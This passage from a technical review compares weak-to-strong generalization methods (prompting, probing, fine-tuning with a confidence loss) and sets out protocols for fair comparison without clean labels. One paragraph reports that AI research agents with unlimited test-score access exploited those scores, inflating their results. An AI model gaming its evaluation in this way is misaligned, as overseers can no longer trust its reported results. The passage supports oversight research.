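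With a given supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it on chess. The researchers therefore split the chess problem into smaller steps, using two intermediate models. The weak supervisor labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labelled new puzzles for the next size up, which then did the same for the student. This recovered more of the gap, especially for the largest students. In early experiments, it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where a bigger difference in size had not reduced the share of the gap recovered.

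### Measuring how much the student copies

The simplest measure of copying is student–supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two models give the same answer. Calculating it requires the supervisor to label the test set too. The measure is much more informative if the experimenter splits the questions by whether the supervisor was right. Suppose a supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly and trains two students.

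| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer where the supervisor is right | 665 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| Same answer where the supervisor is wrong | 180 of 300 | 120 of 300 |
| Agreement | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 84.5% |

Both students agree with the supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, so both must share some of its errors. But student A shares 60% of them and student B only 40%. If *a* is the supervisor's accuracy and *q* is the share of its errors that the student repeats, then on a yes/no task

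agreement − accuracy = (1 − *a*)(2*q* − 1).

The student's accuracy is higher than its agreement with the supervisor exactly when it repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

The student can make the same error as the supervisor without having copied it, because both models may get some questions wrong in the same way. The ceiling model never saw the weak labels, so its rate of shared errors serves as a baseline. If it makes 25% of the supervisor's errors and the student makes 60%, training on weak labels probably accounts for most of the difference.

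In the OpenAI experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisor less, and the drop was greatest on questions that the supervisor got wrong. This was surprising because larger models have more capacity to imitate, and the training rewarded imitation. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. But larger students also have more knowledge, and a correct answer to a yes/no question that the supervisor got wrong is always a disagreement. Their greater knowledge would therefore have caused some of the decline even if their tendency to copy had not changed.

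Longer training can eliminate this advantage. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models to tell harmless chatbot replies from harmful ones. As they added epochs, the students' accuracy fell towards that of their supervisors. The largest GPT-2 model ended up less accurate than the smallest, which had supervised it and scored 90.95%. The students did become better calibrated (their confidence matched their accuracy more closely), but only because the smallest models were better calibrated to begin with.

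Yao and colleagues also prove a limit on what a student can gain:

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − *C*√*D*,

where *D* is the disagreement between the two models and *C* is a constant. Errors and disagreement here are differences between probabilities, measured by a quantity called KL divergence. A student can only be much better than its supervisor if *D* is large, but *D* is what ordinary fine-tuning minimises. A matching upper bound allows the student to be worse than its supervisor by the same amount.

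When the gap between the models is large, the student can start copying the supervisor's errors before it has seen all the data once. On reward modelling, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy rise and then fall within a single epoch, so stopping at the peak would have recovered more of the performance gap. The student has learned a general rule for what the supervisor gets wrong and applies it to new questions, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorises particular examples.

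### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' main remedy was to train the student partly on its own answers. For each example, *f* is the student's probability of "yes" and *f*_w is the supervisor's. The loss is

*L* = (1 − *α*) CE(*f*, *f*_w) + *α* CE(*f*, *f̂*).

CE is the cross-entropy, the same measure of mismatch that the logistic probe used, here for a single example.

The first term rewards the student for matching the weak label, as in plain fine-tuning. The second rewards it for being confident in its current answer, *f̂*, which is 1 if *f* is above a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. The weight *α*, which sets the balance between them, starts at zero and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

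Take a program that is secure. The student gives it an 80% chance of being secure, but the supervisor gives it only 30%. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's current answer is "yes", so *f̂* = 1. Using natural logarithms, the two cross-entropies are

CE(0.8, 0.3) = −[0.3 log 0.8 + 0.7 log 0.2] = 1.19

CE(0.8, 1) = −log 0.8 = 0.22.

If *α* is 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 1.19 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.71. The effect on the student is easier to see in an equivalent form of the loss, which has a single target that mixes the two answers:

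target = (1 − *α*)*f*_w + *α f̂*.

| Weight on the student's answer | Target | Effect on the student's 80% |
|---|---|---|
| *α* = 0 (plain fine-tuning) | 30% | Strong push down |
| *α* = 0.5 | 65% | Weak push down |
| *α* = 0.75 | 82.5% | Slight push up |

The push is proportional to the difference between 80% and the target, which is 50 points in the first row and 15 in the second. In the third row, training makes the student more confident that the supervisor is wrong.

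If the threshold is 50%, the target is never on the opposite side of 50% from the student's current answer once *α* reaches 0.5. From then on, a weak label can lower the student's confidence in its answer to that label's example but cannot reverse the answer. The slow start matters because the weak labels can change the student's answers most easily while *α* is small. Any errors the student still makes when *α* reaches 0.5 will be reinforced by the loss.

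Burns and colleagues didn't fix the threshold at 50% but set it separately for each batch so that exactly half of the examples counted as "yes". This stops the student from becoming ever more confident in the same answer to every question. If most programs in the batch scored above 80%, the example program would count as a "no", and with *α* at 0.5 its target would be 15%. The adjustment usually made little difference but helped a lot in a few cases. It relies on knowing that the classes are balanced. For unbalanced data, the experimenter has to estimate the right proportion from the weak labels, and should give the same estimate to the other methods.

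With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy.

Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with plain fine-tuning. It helped little, and sometimes hurt, when the two models were close in size or on datasets where larger models did worse even with clean labels. EleutherAI, with an 8-billion-parameter student, found only weak evidence of a benefit. A student can also be just as confident when it copies an answer from the question as when it works one out. When Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's verdict into every question, the loss recovered only 4.6% of the gap on average, with a standard error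 more than twice as large.

Because the second term uses no outside labels, some of the recovery may not depend on the supervisor. Shuffling the weak labels, as in the prompting test, would show how much. If the student still recovers most of the gap, the loss is mainly amplifying what the student would have answered anyway.

Burns and colleagues also tried discarding doubtful labels, training only on the 5–20% of examples in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate. At that higher accuracy, most of the discarded labels are correct, and the student loses the information in them.

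### Results on newer open models

Plain fine-tuning has not done better on recent models. In the *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* project, Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base on chat preferences, maths solutions and code. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including training on all the weak labels and training on only the confident ones. Most methods recovered about 20% of the gap, and the best result on chat preferences was 23%. Part of the maths and code tests used harder problems, and the chat test used different datasets, so unfamiliar data also lowered these scores somewhat.

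The AI agents in the same project then found methods that recovered up to 97% on chat preferences. Several of them combined the weak labels with the student's own view of the examples before any fine-tuning:

- One method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the student's activations. It favoured labels that a probe could predict and that similar examples shared.
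- Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely the supervisor was to be wrong on each example. It combined this estimate with the student's zero-shot answer to produce a corrected label, trained the student on the corrected labels, and repeated the process.
- A third, with a PGR of 0.93, ran contrast-consistent search on the student's activations and gave more weight to examples where the result agreed with the weak label.

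Because the agents could make unlimited submissions, results on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on code. The second-best recovered 75% on maths but lowered performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's zero-shot answers, which were much worse for code. On Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, the label-correcting method improved accuracy by only half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers blame a weak signal from the base model, which they had asked only to choose between "A" and "B".

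These failures have the same cause as those of the confidence loss. A method that corrects the supervisor with the student's own answers works only when those answers are already fairly good. A comparison should therefore report the student's zero-shot score on each task, which gives some idea of whether such a method is likely to work.

*Trust Functions* (2026) uses the supervisor, rather than the student, to find label errors. It trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's activations whether each weak label is correct, then fine-tunes the student only on labels that the network rates highly. The paper reports results almost as good as with clean labels, and further gains from using each trained student as the next supervisor. The method can't be used with human supervisors because it needs the supervisor's activations.

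### Training on the task's text first

Another approach is to train the student to predict the task's unlabelled text before fine-tuning it on weak labels, to make the right concept more salient. The idea comes from an older finding that a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews develops a clear internal representation of whether a review is positive.

Burns and colleagues tested this on reward modelling, using text that included every reply in the dataset, even those that people had ranked worst. The student therefore couldn't learn which replies people preferred just from their presence in the text. Combining this step with stopping training at the best moment raised the PGR to about 30–40%, similar to the results for language tasks and chess. But choosing that moment required clean labels, so an experimenter with only weak labels might not get the whole gain.

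In a comparison that uses this step, the text must not reveal the answers, as it would if a dataset contained more correct solutions than incorrect ones. The prompting and probing tests should also use the same updated model. Otherwise, fine-tuning gets credit for an improvement that might have helped all three methods.

### How weak labels could bring out a feature

Fine-tuning on weak labels seems to improve the student's features. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a student on weak labels, then used clean labels to fit a probe to its activations. The probe reached 78% accuracy, noticeably better than the fine-tuned student's own answers. This closed 60% of the gap between probing the original model with clean labels and fine-tuning it with clean labels. Training on the weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even though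 the student's output still reflected some of the supervisor's mistakes.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how this could happen. It represents each input as a list of *d* numbers and each task as one direction in that *d*-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed the target task's direction down to a smaller space of *s* dimensions, but the student has not yet learned the direction itself. The supervisor is a small network that has already learned it well. The student draws inputs mostly from the smaller space and updates its weights after the supervisor scores each one.

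At first, the student's neurons point in random directions within the smaller space, so their alignment with the target is only about 1/√*s*, where 1 would be perfect. Call this alignment *z*. After each update with learning rate *η*, it becomes approximately

*z* × (1 + *cη*),

where *c* is a positive constant. The alignment therefore grows like compound interest until it is large. The number of examples needed is about *s*^(3/2), ignoring constants and logarithms, and does not depend on *d*. In the simulation, *s* was 128 and *d* was 1,024, which gives roughly 1,400 examples. Training from clean labels on inputs from the whole space would take about 100 million by the same kind of estimate. Part of the saving comes from searching fewer dimensions. The rest comes from a transformation of the supervisor's scores. Without it, growth in this simulation would be proportional to *z*³ instead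 of *z*, which is 128 times slower at the start.

The simulation agreed with the theory. After 10,000 updates, target neurons that met the theory's starting conditions had an alignment of about 0.95, and neurons for a second, related task had kept their original direction. With clean labels and inputs from the whole space, the target neurons had still not converged after 20 million updates, and many of the second task's neurons had turned towards the target. The student would have lost some of its ability at the second task before fully learning the target task.

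This comparison does not show that weak labels disrupt a model less than clean ones, because the inputs and the transformation changed along with the labels. The theory is further from a language model than its title suggests. It covers only the training of the first layer in two-layer networks. The inputs follow a normal distribution and are chosen by the student, whereas Burns and colleagues used a fixed dataset. The proof also requires the reward to be the same at both ends of the target direction, which excludes a direction like truth, where one end should score high and the other low.

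The largest gap concerns accuracy. In the theory, the student's error in finding the target direction has a lower limit set partly by the supervisor's error. Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses its supervisor because it learns the target task and keeps its other abilities, which the supervisor never had. That could explain how fine-tuning draws out a feature from a few weak labels without erasing the rest of the model. But a PGR above zero requires the student to beat its supervisor on the target task itself.

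The theory suggests a possible drawback of training on the task's text first. Awano and Suzuki interpret that step as concentrating the student's inputs on the target task, which should help the student find the direction more accurately. But this step may also pull neurons for other tasks towards the target, making them more likely to change when the weak-label training begins.

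## Choosing settings and matching the methods without clean labels

Each method has settings, such as the wording of the prompt, the layer to probe, the weight of the L2 penalty and the number of epochs. Researchers usually try several values and keep whichever scores best on clean labels, but someone with only weak labels could not do that. In an experiment that simulates this situation, researchers must therefore choose every setting without clean labels, and use those labels only to score the finished methods and to set the ceilings.

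### How clean labels slip in

The choice of when to stop fine-tuning can make a large difference. When Burns and colleagues stopped training at the step with the highest test accuracy, PGR on the language tasks was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and about 10 points higher than when they stopped according to weakly labelled validation examples. On reward modelling, the gain over the end of training was about 5 points. They call choosing the stopping point by test accuracy "cheating" and did not use it for their main results.

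Using clean labels to decide when to stop training can also distort a comparison, because some methods benefit more than others. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, stopping on clean labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 15 points for plain fine-tuning but by only about 5 for the confidence loss. Stopping both methods on clean labels would therefore have made the confidence loss's advantage look about 10 points smaller.

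*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why it matters when training stops. In its model of training with abundant data, the student reaches an early point where it fits every training example with a correct label and none with a wrong one. In the paper's experiments, accuracy often fell after this phase and levelled off near or below the supervisor's.

Probes have more settings than fine-tuning, and each can be tried in seconds. Canavan and colleagues used clean labels both to set the sign of their unsupervised probes and to choose the layer. They took the layer where contrast-consistent search (CCS) did best on ordinary GSM8K problems. For their tests on political statements, this means borrowing a setting from another task, which someone with only weak labels could also do. But some of their other tests used GSM8K problems with distracting features added, and for those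 the choice comes close to tuning on the test task. It may also favour CCS over probes that work better at other layers. Using clean labels this way probably doesn't undermine their main finding, that no method was reliable, since the help should have made the probes look better.

### How the best of 20 layers beats one prompt

Suppose an experimenter compares a single prompt with a probe on each of 20 layers, using 500 test questions. The prompt and all 20 probes have the same true accuracy, 70%. Each measured score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points, so the scores will scatter around 70% by chance.

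The experimenter reports the best layer. If the scores are independent, the highest of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, which is 3.8 points here. The prompt had only one try and scores 70% on average. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, the results would look like this:

| | Prompt | Best of 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average reported accuracy | 70% | 73.8% |
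| PGR | 50% | 69% |

Suppose a prompt and probes on 20 different layers are all equally good, and the prompt is compared with the best-scoring probe. The probe will win about 95% of the time, because the prompt wins only if it happens to get the highest of the 21 scores. In about a fifth of such experiments, the probe's lead would pass an ordinary 5% significance test that ignored the other 19 layers.

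Neighbouring layers hold similar information and are tested on the same questions, so their real scores are not independent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.75, the probe's average lead halves to 1.9 points, but it still scores higher 95% of the time. Trying 20 prompts as well would remove most of the bias between the methods, but both would then score too high. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and scoring it on another fixes this. If clean labels are not allowed, only weak labels are available for the first set.

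### True few-shot evaluation

Prompting researchers met the same problem earlier. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that papers which claimed to use a handful of examples often relied on many more to choose the prompt. They distinguish three situations:

- In **tuned few-shot learning**, the model gets a few examples, but the researcher chooses settings on a large labelled development set.
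- In **multi-distribution few-shot learning**, the researcher has labelled data from other tasks and can choose settings there.
- In **true few-shot learning**, the few examples are all there is, for choosing settings as well as for learning.

A "zero-shot" score may still depend on many labels. Perez and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an image classifier whose developers tuned its prompts on 1.28 million labelled images and reported a 5% gain in accuracy. If a prompt is copied from an earlier paper that tuned it on the same dataset, the new score also depends on the labels used in that tuning.

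They then tested how well a researcher could choose a prompt using only a few labelled examples. The task was to complete facts of 41 kinds, such as a person's birthplace, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. They used cross-validation on five labelled examples, putting four in the prompt, measuring how well the model predicted the fifth, and repeating this until each example had been held out once. Across nine models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation, the chosen prompts scored 5–7 points below the best prompts and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. In about 27% of cases, the choice lowered accuracy by around 13% compared with an average prompt. Using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement.

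Part of the 5–7 points may be luck, as in the 20-layer example, because the "best" prompt was the one with the highest held-out accuracy. But fine-tuning gave a similar result. Using cross-validation on 32 examples to choose among 16 combinations of stopping point and one other setting gave an average score of 73.0 across eight tasks, compared with 73.9 for a random combination and 77.2 for the best.

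Schick and Schütze (2022), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that there is no need to find the best prompt. Their method fine-tunes a separate model with each of several prompts, uses the models together to label new examples, and trains a final classifier on those examples. On three datasets with 23 prompts each, the final classifier beat even the best single prompt. Four prompts were nearly as good as 23, and adding prompts made of random words hardly hurt as long as a few good ones remained.

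Schick and Schütze then applied the method to RAFT, a set of 11 practical tasks with 50 labelled examples each and no labelled development set. It averaged 69.6 out of 100, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-expert humans. This is strong evidence that good results are possible without tuning on the target task. It is not strictly true few-shot learning, because they had learned from the three earlier datasets which style of prompt to use and how many prompts, though a real user could do the same.

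Weak supervision is a harder case than either study considered, because the few labels available may themselves be wrong.

### Choosing with weak labels, or with none

The table gives an alternative for each of the main settings.

| Setting | Choice that uses clean labels | Choice that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Template with the highest accuracy | Average score over several templates fixed in advance |
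| Probe layer | Layer with the highest accuracy | Depth fixed in advance, or layer with the lowest CCS loss |
| Sign of an unsupervised probe | Sign with the higher test AUROC | Sign that agrees with most weak labels |
| L2 penalty | Penalty with the highest accuracy | Penalty that best predicts held-out weak labels |
| Stopping point | Peak of test accuracy | Fixed number of epochs, or peak agreement with held-out weak labels |

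One method that AI agents devised in the *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* project chooses its settings without clean labels. According to Wen and colleagues, it keeps the layer with the lowest CCS loss and uses the weak labels to choose the sign. Burns and colleagues likewise used agreement with weak validation labels to decide when to stop training their linear probes.

Weak validation labels are a poor guide for choosing settings, however. If 30% are wrong at random, a 2-point difference in accuracy between two layers shrinks to a 0.8-point difference in agreement with the labels, and detecting it takes six or seven times as many examples. If the errors follow a pattern, the comparison is biased towards whichever setting reproduces that pattern best.

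Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, measured how much worse methods perform when their settings are chosen without clean labels. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on eight datasets with labels from sources such as keyword rules. Some of their training methods were designed to resist label noise. Every method beat the weak labels it had learned from when they chose settings on clean validation labels. When they used weak validation labels instead, the methods barely beat the labels they had learned from, and did no better than with settings picked at random.

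The OpenAI students, by contrast, usually outperformed their supervisors even when the stopping point was chosen with weak labels or training ran for a fixed length. One likely reason is that a keyword rule is much easier to copy than a small model's mistakes. Another is that the OpenAI team tuned its settings with clean labels on 8 of the 22 language datasets, using smaller models, and then used the same settings on the rest. This is reasonable if the other tasks are different and every method gets the same help.

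Some failures are visible without labels. Schick and Schütze restarted a fine-tuning run if the model got fewer than half of its training examples right, or if it gave the same answer to every input. The second check works equally well with weak labels, but constant answers are not necessarily a fault. On one RAFT task, 49 of the 50 training examples had the same label.

### A matching protocol

Keeping clean labels out makes each method's score honest, but a fair comparison also requires that no method gets more data, more attempts or luckier draws than another. A protocol for this has seven steps:

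1. List the candidate settings for each method, and the rule for choosing among them, before scoring anything.
2. Draw one set of examples and give every method the same examples with the same weak labels.
3. Count validation labels towards the total. A method that trains on 400 labels and stops according to another 100 has used 500.
4. Give each method the same number of candidate settings and about the same amount of the researchers' time.
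5. Repeat everything with several draws of examples and several random seeds, using the same draws for all methods.
6. Score each finished method once on the clean test labels.
7. Run the comparison on many datasets, and test the differences between methods dataset by dataset.

Steps 1, 3 and 6 follow the recommendations of Perez and colleagues, who also ask researchers to report every setting they tried and the total number of test evaluations. They advise against reusing settings that others tuned on the same benchmark.

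Step 2 is awkward when a prompt holds only 16 examples but fine-tuning could use 5,000. The experimenter can run two comparisons. The first gives every method the same 16 examples and shows which makes the best use of very few labels. The second lets each method use as many of the 5,000 as it can, which is closer to the choice a practitioner faces.

In step 4, the number of attempts is a fairer basis for matching the methods than computing time, because an experimenter can fit thousands of probes in the time one fine-tuning run takes. In the Anthropic project, two people tuned the existing methods for seven days, while nine AI agents spent a combined 800 hours looking for better ones, with unlimited access to test scores. Some of the agents' much higher PGR must come from the search itself. Wen and colleagues tried limiting the number of submissions, but this stopped the agents from exploiting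 the scores only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. They recommend testing the resulting methods on entirely new datasets, and in their own tests of this kind they allowed new settings but no changes to the method.

Step 5 requires several draws because the choice of examples affects all three methods. For each task and training-set size, Schick and Schütze used five training sets and averaged the results. When every method gets the same draws, an unusually bad set of labels lowers all the scores and has less effect on the differences between them.

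In step 7, the experimenter also works with differences, averaging over seeds, subtracting one method's score from the other's on each dataset, and checking whether the differences consistently favor one method. The simplest check is the sign test, which counts wins. If two methods are equally good, one or the other will win on at least 8 of 10 datasets about 11% of the time, and on at least 9 of 10 about 2% of the time, so 8 wins out of 10 is only weak evidence. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of each difference and can detect smaller effects.

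Running ten seeds on one dataset cannot show whether a result extends to other tasks, so it doesn't replace testing on ten datasets. Closely related datasets also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. For example, four of the 22 OpenAI language tasks came from a single ethics benchmark.

### Tasks the model saw in pretraining

Even a perfectly matched comparison may favour prompting if the tasks resemble the model's pretraining data. A base model continues text the way similar text continued in that data. If the data included science quizzes with answers, a prompt laid out like a quiz elicits something the model has already learned to do. Probing and fine-tuning may also benefit from this resemblance, but they rely on it less.

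Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. They think GPT-4's pretraining data very likely contained questions like those in their science dataset, and it certainly contained chess games. They conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, but did not test this. If they are right, prompting would do worse on abilities that a model has developed without human demonstrations in its training data, which is the case they ultimately care about.

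Their experiment with AlexNet as the supervisor does exclude leakage. Both students came from DINO, a training method that uses unlabelled pictures, so their pretraining included no examples of the task of naming the main object in a photograph. AlexNet labelled 40,000 ImageNet photographs, and linear probes trained on those labels recovered roughly 40–60% of the gap on 10,000 other photographs.

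So weak labels can bring out an ability even when the student was not trained on the task in pretraining, and the share recovered is similar to that on many of the language tasks. The test is less useful for comparing the three methods because it covers only probing. DINO models can't be prompted with a question, and the researchers did not fine-tune the students. The test also involved only one supervisor and two students. The researchers trained one probe for 20 epochs and the other for 5 without explaining the difference, and a protocol should fix such choices in advance.

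Researchers can partly check for leakage in language models by including tasks written after the pretraining data ends, or built from private material, and reporting those results separately. If prompting's lead over the other methods shrinks on those tasks, leakage is a likely cause.

### When some clean labels exist

The rule is stricter than most practical projects need, because somebody can usually check a few dozen labels and it would be foolish not to. But some tasks are beyond any human's ability to judge. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. A method could fail at such a task without anyone finding out until the damage was done, so a comparison meant to inform such uses should keep to the rule.

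When clean labels exist, researchers can use them to choose settings, but should then count them as part of the supervision. Every method should get the same clean labels, and the comparison needs an extra baseline that trains directly on them. Benchmarks have often omitted this baseline. *Losses over Labels* (2022) points out that WRENCH, a standard collection of weakly labelled datasets, sets aside 10% of its data as clean validation examples, and that this is often enough data to train a good model directly.

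Zhu and colleagues ran that baseline on the eight WRENCH datasets they used. Fine-tuning on the full clean validation sets beat nearly all the weak-supervision methods. With fewer than five clean examples per class, training on them did worse than a leading weak-supervision method that used them only to choose settings. On most of the classification tasks, training on them did better once there were 10–20 per class. For finding names in text, it did better from 50 sentences on one dataset and from 400 on another, where 400 was only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences. Combining weak and clean labels worked better still, and the simple method of fine-tuning on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones was hard to beat.

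*Stronger Than You Think* (2025) disputes how far these results extend and attributes them to simple datasets. It proposes five harder tasks, with many classes, unbalanced classes or specialist subject matter, and reports that weak supervision is more useful there. With 77 classes, for example, ten clean labels per class means 770 labels. The point at which clean labels become the better use of effort therefore depends on the task.

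A small number of clean labels goes further when the experimenter chooses carefully what to label. The mathematics in Li and Cai's paper shows why. If two trained students give outputs *s* and *s*′, and the true answer is *f*, the difference between their average squared errors is

mean(*s*²) − mean(*s*′²) − 2 × mean[*f*(*s* − *s*′)].

Only the last term depends on the true labels, and examples on which the students agree contribute nothing to it. The other terms need only unlabelled data. For linear students that learn from *m* supervisors, Li and Cai prove that the number of clean labels needed to choose the supervisors' weights depends on at most *m* − 1 unknown directions, however many activations the student has.

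For a yes/no task, this means checking the examples on which two candidates disagree. Suppose probes on two layers give different answers to 100 of 1,000 unlabelled questions. An expert checks 50 of these, chosen at random, and finds that the first probe is right on 32 and the second on 18. The first probe's estimated lead is 10% × (32 − 18)/50, or 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the expert had checked 50 questions drawn at random from all 1,000, the probes would have disagreed on only about five, and the standard error would have been about 4.5 points.

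## What the methods recovered on the same tasks

An ideal comparison would give prompting, probing and fine-tuning the same weak labels on the same tasks. Each published study does only part of this. Most leave out one of the methods, some use clean labels, and several give one method hundreds of times more examples than another. The results are still fairly consistent when sorted by student model size and number of labels.

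### Five weak labels against a whole training set

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares prompting with fine-tuning on seven language tasks. With clean labels, zero-shot and five-shot prompting both did poorly for most student sizes. Their accuracy rose steeply for the largest students, for which five-shot prompting did about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

The OpenAI team next had the weak supervisor label the five examples in the prompt. This lowered accuracy, though stronger supervisors gave better results. Small students did much worse with the weakly labelled prompt than with plain fine-tuning on weak labels, while the largest students did as well or better with the prompt. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers, still generally did better than both.

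Five weak labels are a poor training set. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, only 17% of five-example prompts have every label right, and the average prompt has one and a half wrong. Such a prompt can compete with fine-tuning on a whole dataset only if the student needs little more than to be shown what the task is. Without a random-label control, it is unclear how much the labels showed this and how much the format of the examples did. The tasks may also have resembled GPT-4's pretraining data, which would favour prompting.

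The same paper compares probing with fine-tuning on a subset of its language tasks. With clean labels, fine-tuned models scored 82% and probes scored 72%. Fine-tuning the student on weak labels before training the probe on clean labels raised the probe's score to 78%. The team therefore suggests fine-tuning on weak labels first, to make the concept more linear, and then extracting it with a probing method designed for weak labels.

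Probes may be able to do better than 72%. Burns and colleagues probed only the final activations, which the model turns directly into a prediction of the next token. In the models that Galatolo and Beloucif tested, probes did best in the middle-to-late layers.

### Probes trained on weak labels

Burns and colleagues also trained probes on weak labels. As with fine-tuning, accuracy was lower than with clean labels. EleutherAI compared such probes with students fine-tuned on the same weak labels, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. They fine-tuned the student for up to three epochs with rank-8 LoRA and the confidence loss, and used weak validation labels to decide when to stop. The fine-tuned student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets that had a gap to recover.

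The team fitted two kinds of probe to activations from layer 16 of the student's 32 layers: a logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour probe. The nearest-neighbour probe finds the 50 training examples whose activations are closest to those of a new example and predicts from their weak labels. It isn't linear, but like a linear probe it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

EleutherAI had a reason to expect probes to do well. The weak labels fit the supervisor's rules of thumb better than they fit the truth, so a student that learns only from the labels should end up with the rules of thumb. But after pretraining, the true concept is already easy for the student to represent, so a method that relies more on the prominent features of the student's activations should copy fewer errors. Using more neighbours or a higher L2 penalty makes a probe rely more on those features.

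Both probes did poorly on many datasets and beat the fine-tuned student only occasionally. Changing their settings didn't fix this. On most datasets, the nearest-neighbour probe got steadily worse as the number of neighbours rose above 50. Middle layers did a little better than early or late ones, but no combination of layer and penalty was clearly better than the original choice.

The team also used the probes to clean up the labels before fine-tuning. They tried dropping the 10% of examples whose weak labels differed most from the probe's predictions and, separately, replacing every weak label with the probe's prediction. Both did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. The team also used the fine-tuned student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.

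Dropping a tenth of the data could not have helped much anyway. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even a perfect filter that removed only wrong labels would leave 15 wrong out of every 90, an error rate of 17%. The filters that worked in later projects removed more data or used better labels. One successful method in Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* project discarded half of the examples, and the filter in *Trust Functions* learns from a set of clean labels which weak labels are reliable. EleutherAI's probes learned from the weak labels, so they would tend to keep any errors that follow a pattern.

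The relabelling results have a similar explanation. Galatolo and Beloucif used a probe to label data for fine-tuning, which turned 500 labelled pairs into as many as 50,000. EleutherAI's probe relabelled examples that already had labels, so the student got no additional data to make up for the probe's mistakes.

### Weak evidence for the confidence loss

EleutherAI also found that the confidence loss did better than plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two were equally good, the probability of 16 or more wins would be only 1.3% by a sign test. But a one-sided *t*-test gave *p* = .135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave *p* = .079. These two tests also take into account the size of each difference, so the confidence loss evidently did better often but by small amounts, and some of the larger differences were on the five datasets where it did worse.

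EleutherAI's result is consistent with OpenAI's. The confidence loss also made little difference in the part of OpenAI's results that corresponds to EleutherAI's models. EleutherAI's student had about 256 times as much pretraining compute as its supervisor, by its rule of thumb that compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. OpenAI's large gains came from much wider gaps.

Newer results vary just as much from one dataset to another. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports these shares of the gap recovered by fine-tuning with the confidence loss:

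| Supervisor | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 59% | 33% | 21% |

Plain fine-tuning recovered a positive share on every task, so on BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, the confidence loss changed the recovered share from positive to negative. The paper's own method uses a classifier to estimate which questions the student can answer without help, and relies less on weak labels for those. It beat the confidence loss in all six cases, by 4 to 26 points.

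EleutherAI concluded that plain weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That may be true of these datasets and this pair of models, but it doesn't hold generally, because the AI agents in the Anthropic project found methods that recovered far more of the gap than the existing ones.

### Equal spending instead of equal labels

A project with a fixed budget can often choose between many cheap labels and a few good ones. Mallen and Belrose compared methods at equal cost, using hypothetical prices of $1 for a clean label and 50 cents, 10 cents or 1 cent for a weak one. Validation labels counted towards the cost. They again used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student, which trained on weak labels first and then on a separate set of clean ones.

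With weak labels at 10 cents, they found three budget regimes:

- In the quantity-dominant regime, up to about $64, it was best to buy only weak labels. Neither kind of label was affordable in large enough numbers to finish training the student, so each dollar did most good where it bought the most examples.
- In the mixed regime, from about $256 to $512, it was best to buy both. The student could learn nearly all it was going to learn from weak labels, and the money left over did more good when spent on clean ones.
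- In the quality-dominant regime, from about $1,024, clean labels alone were enough to train the student well.

A better supervisor made the mixed regime less pronounced, because weak labels were then more effective on their own.

The table gives the average accuracy at the 10-cent price on HellaSwag, SocialIQA and CosmosQA, three tasks that mostly test common sense. The figure in brackets is the share of weak labels in the best mixture.

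| Method | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 58% (all) | 58% (all) | 58% (all) | 58% (all) | 58% (all) |
| Fine-tuning | 60% (all) | 70% (all) | 77% (90%) | 82% (30%) | 87% (none) |
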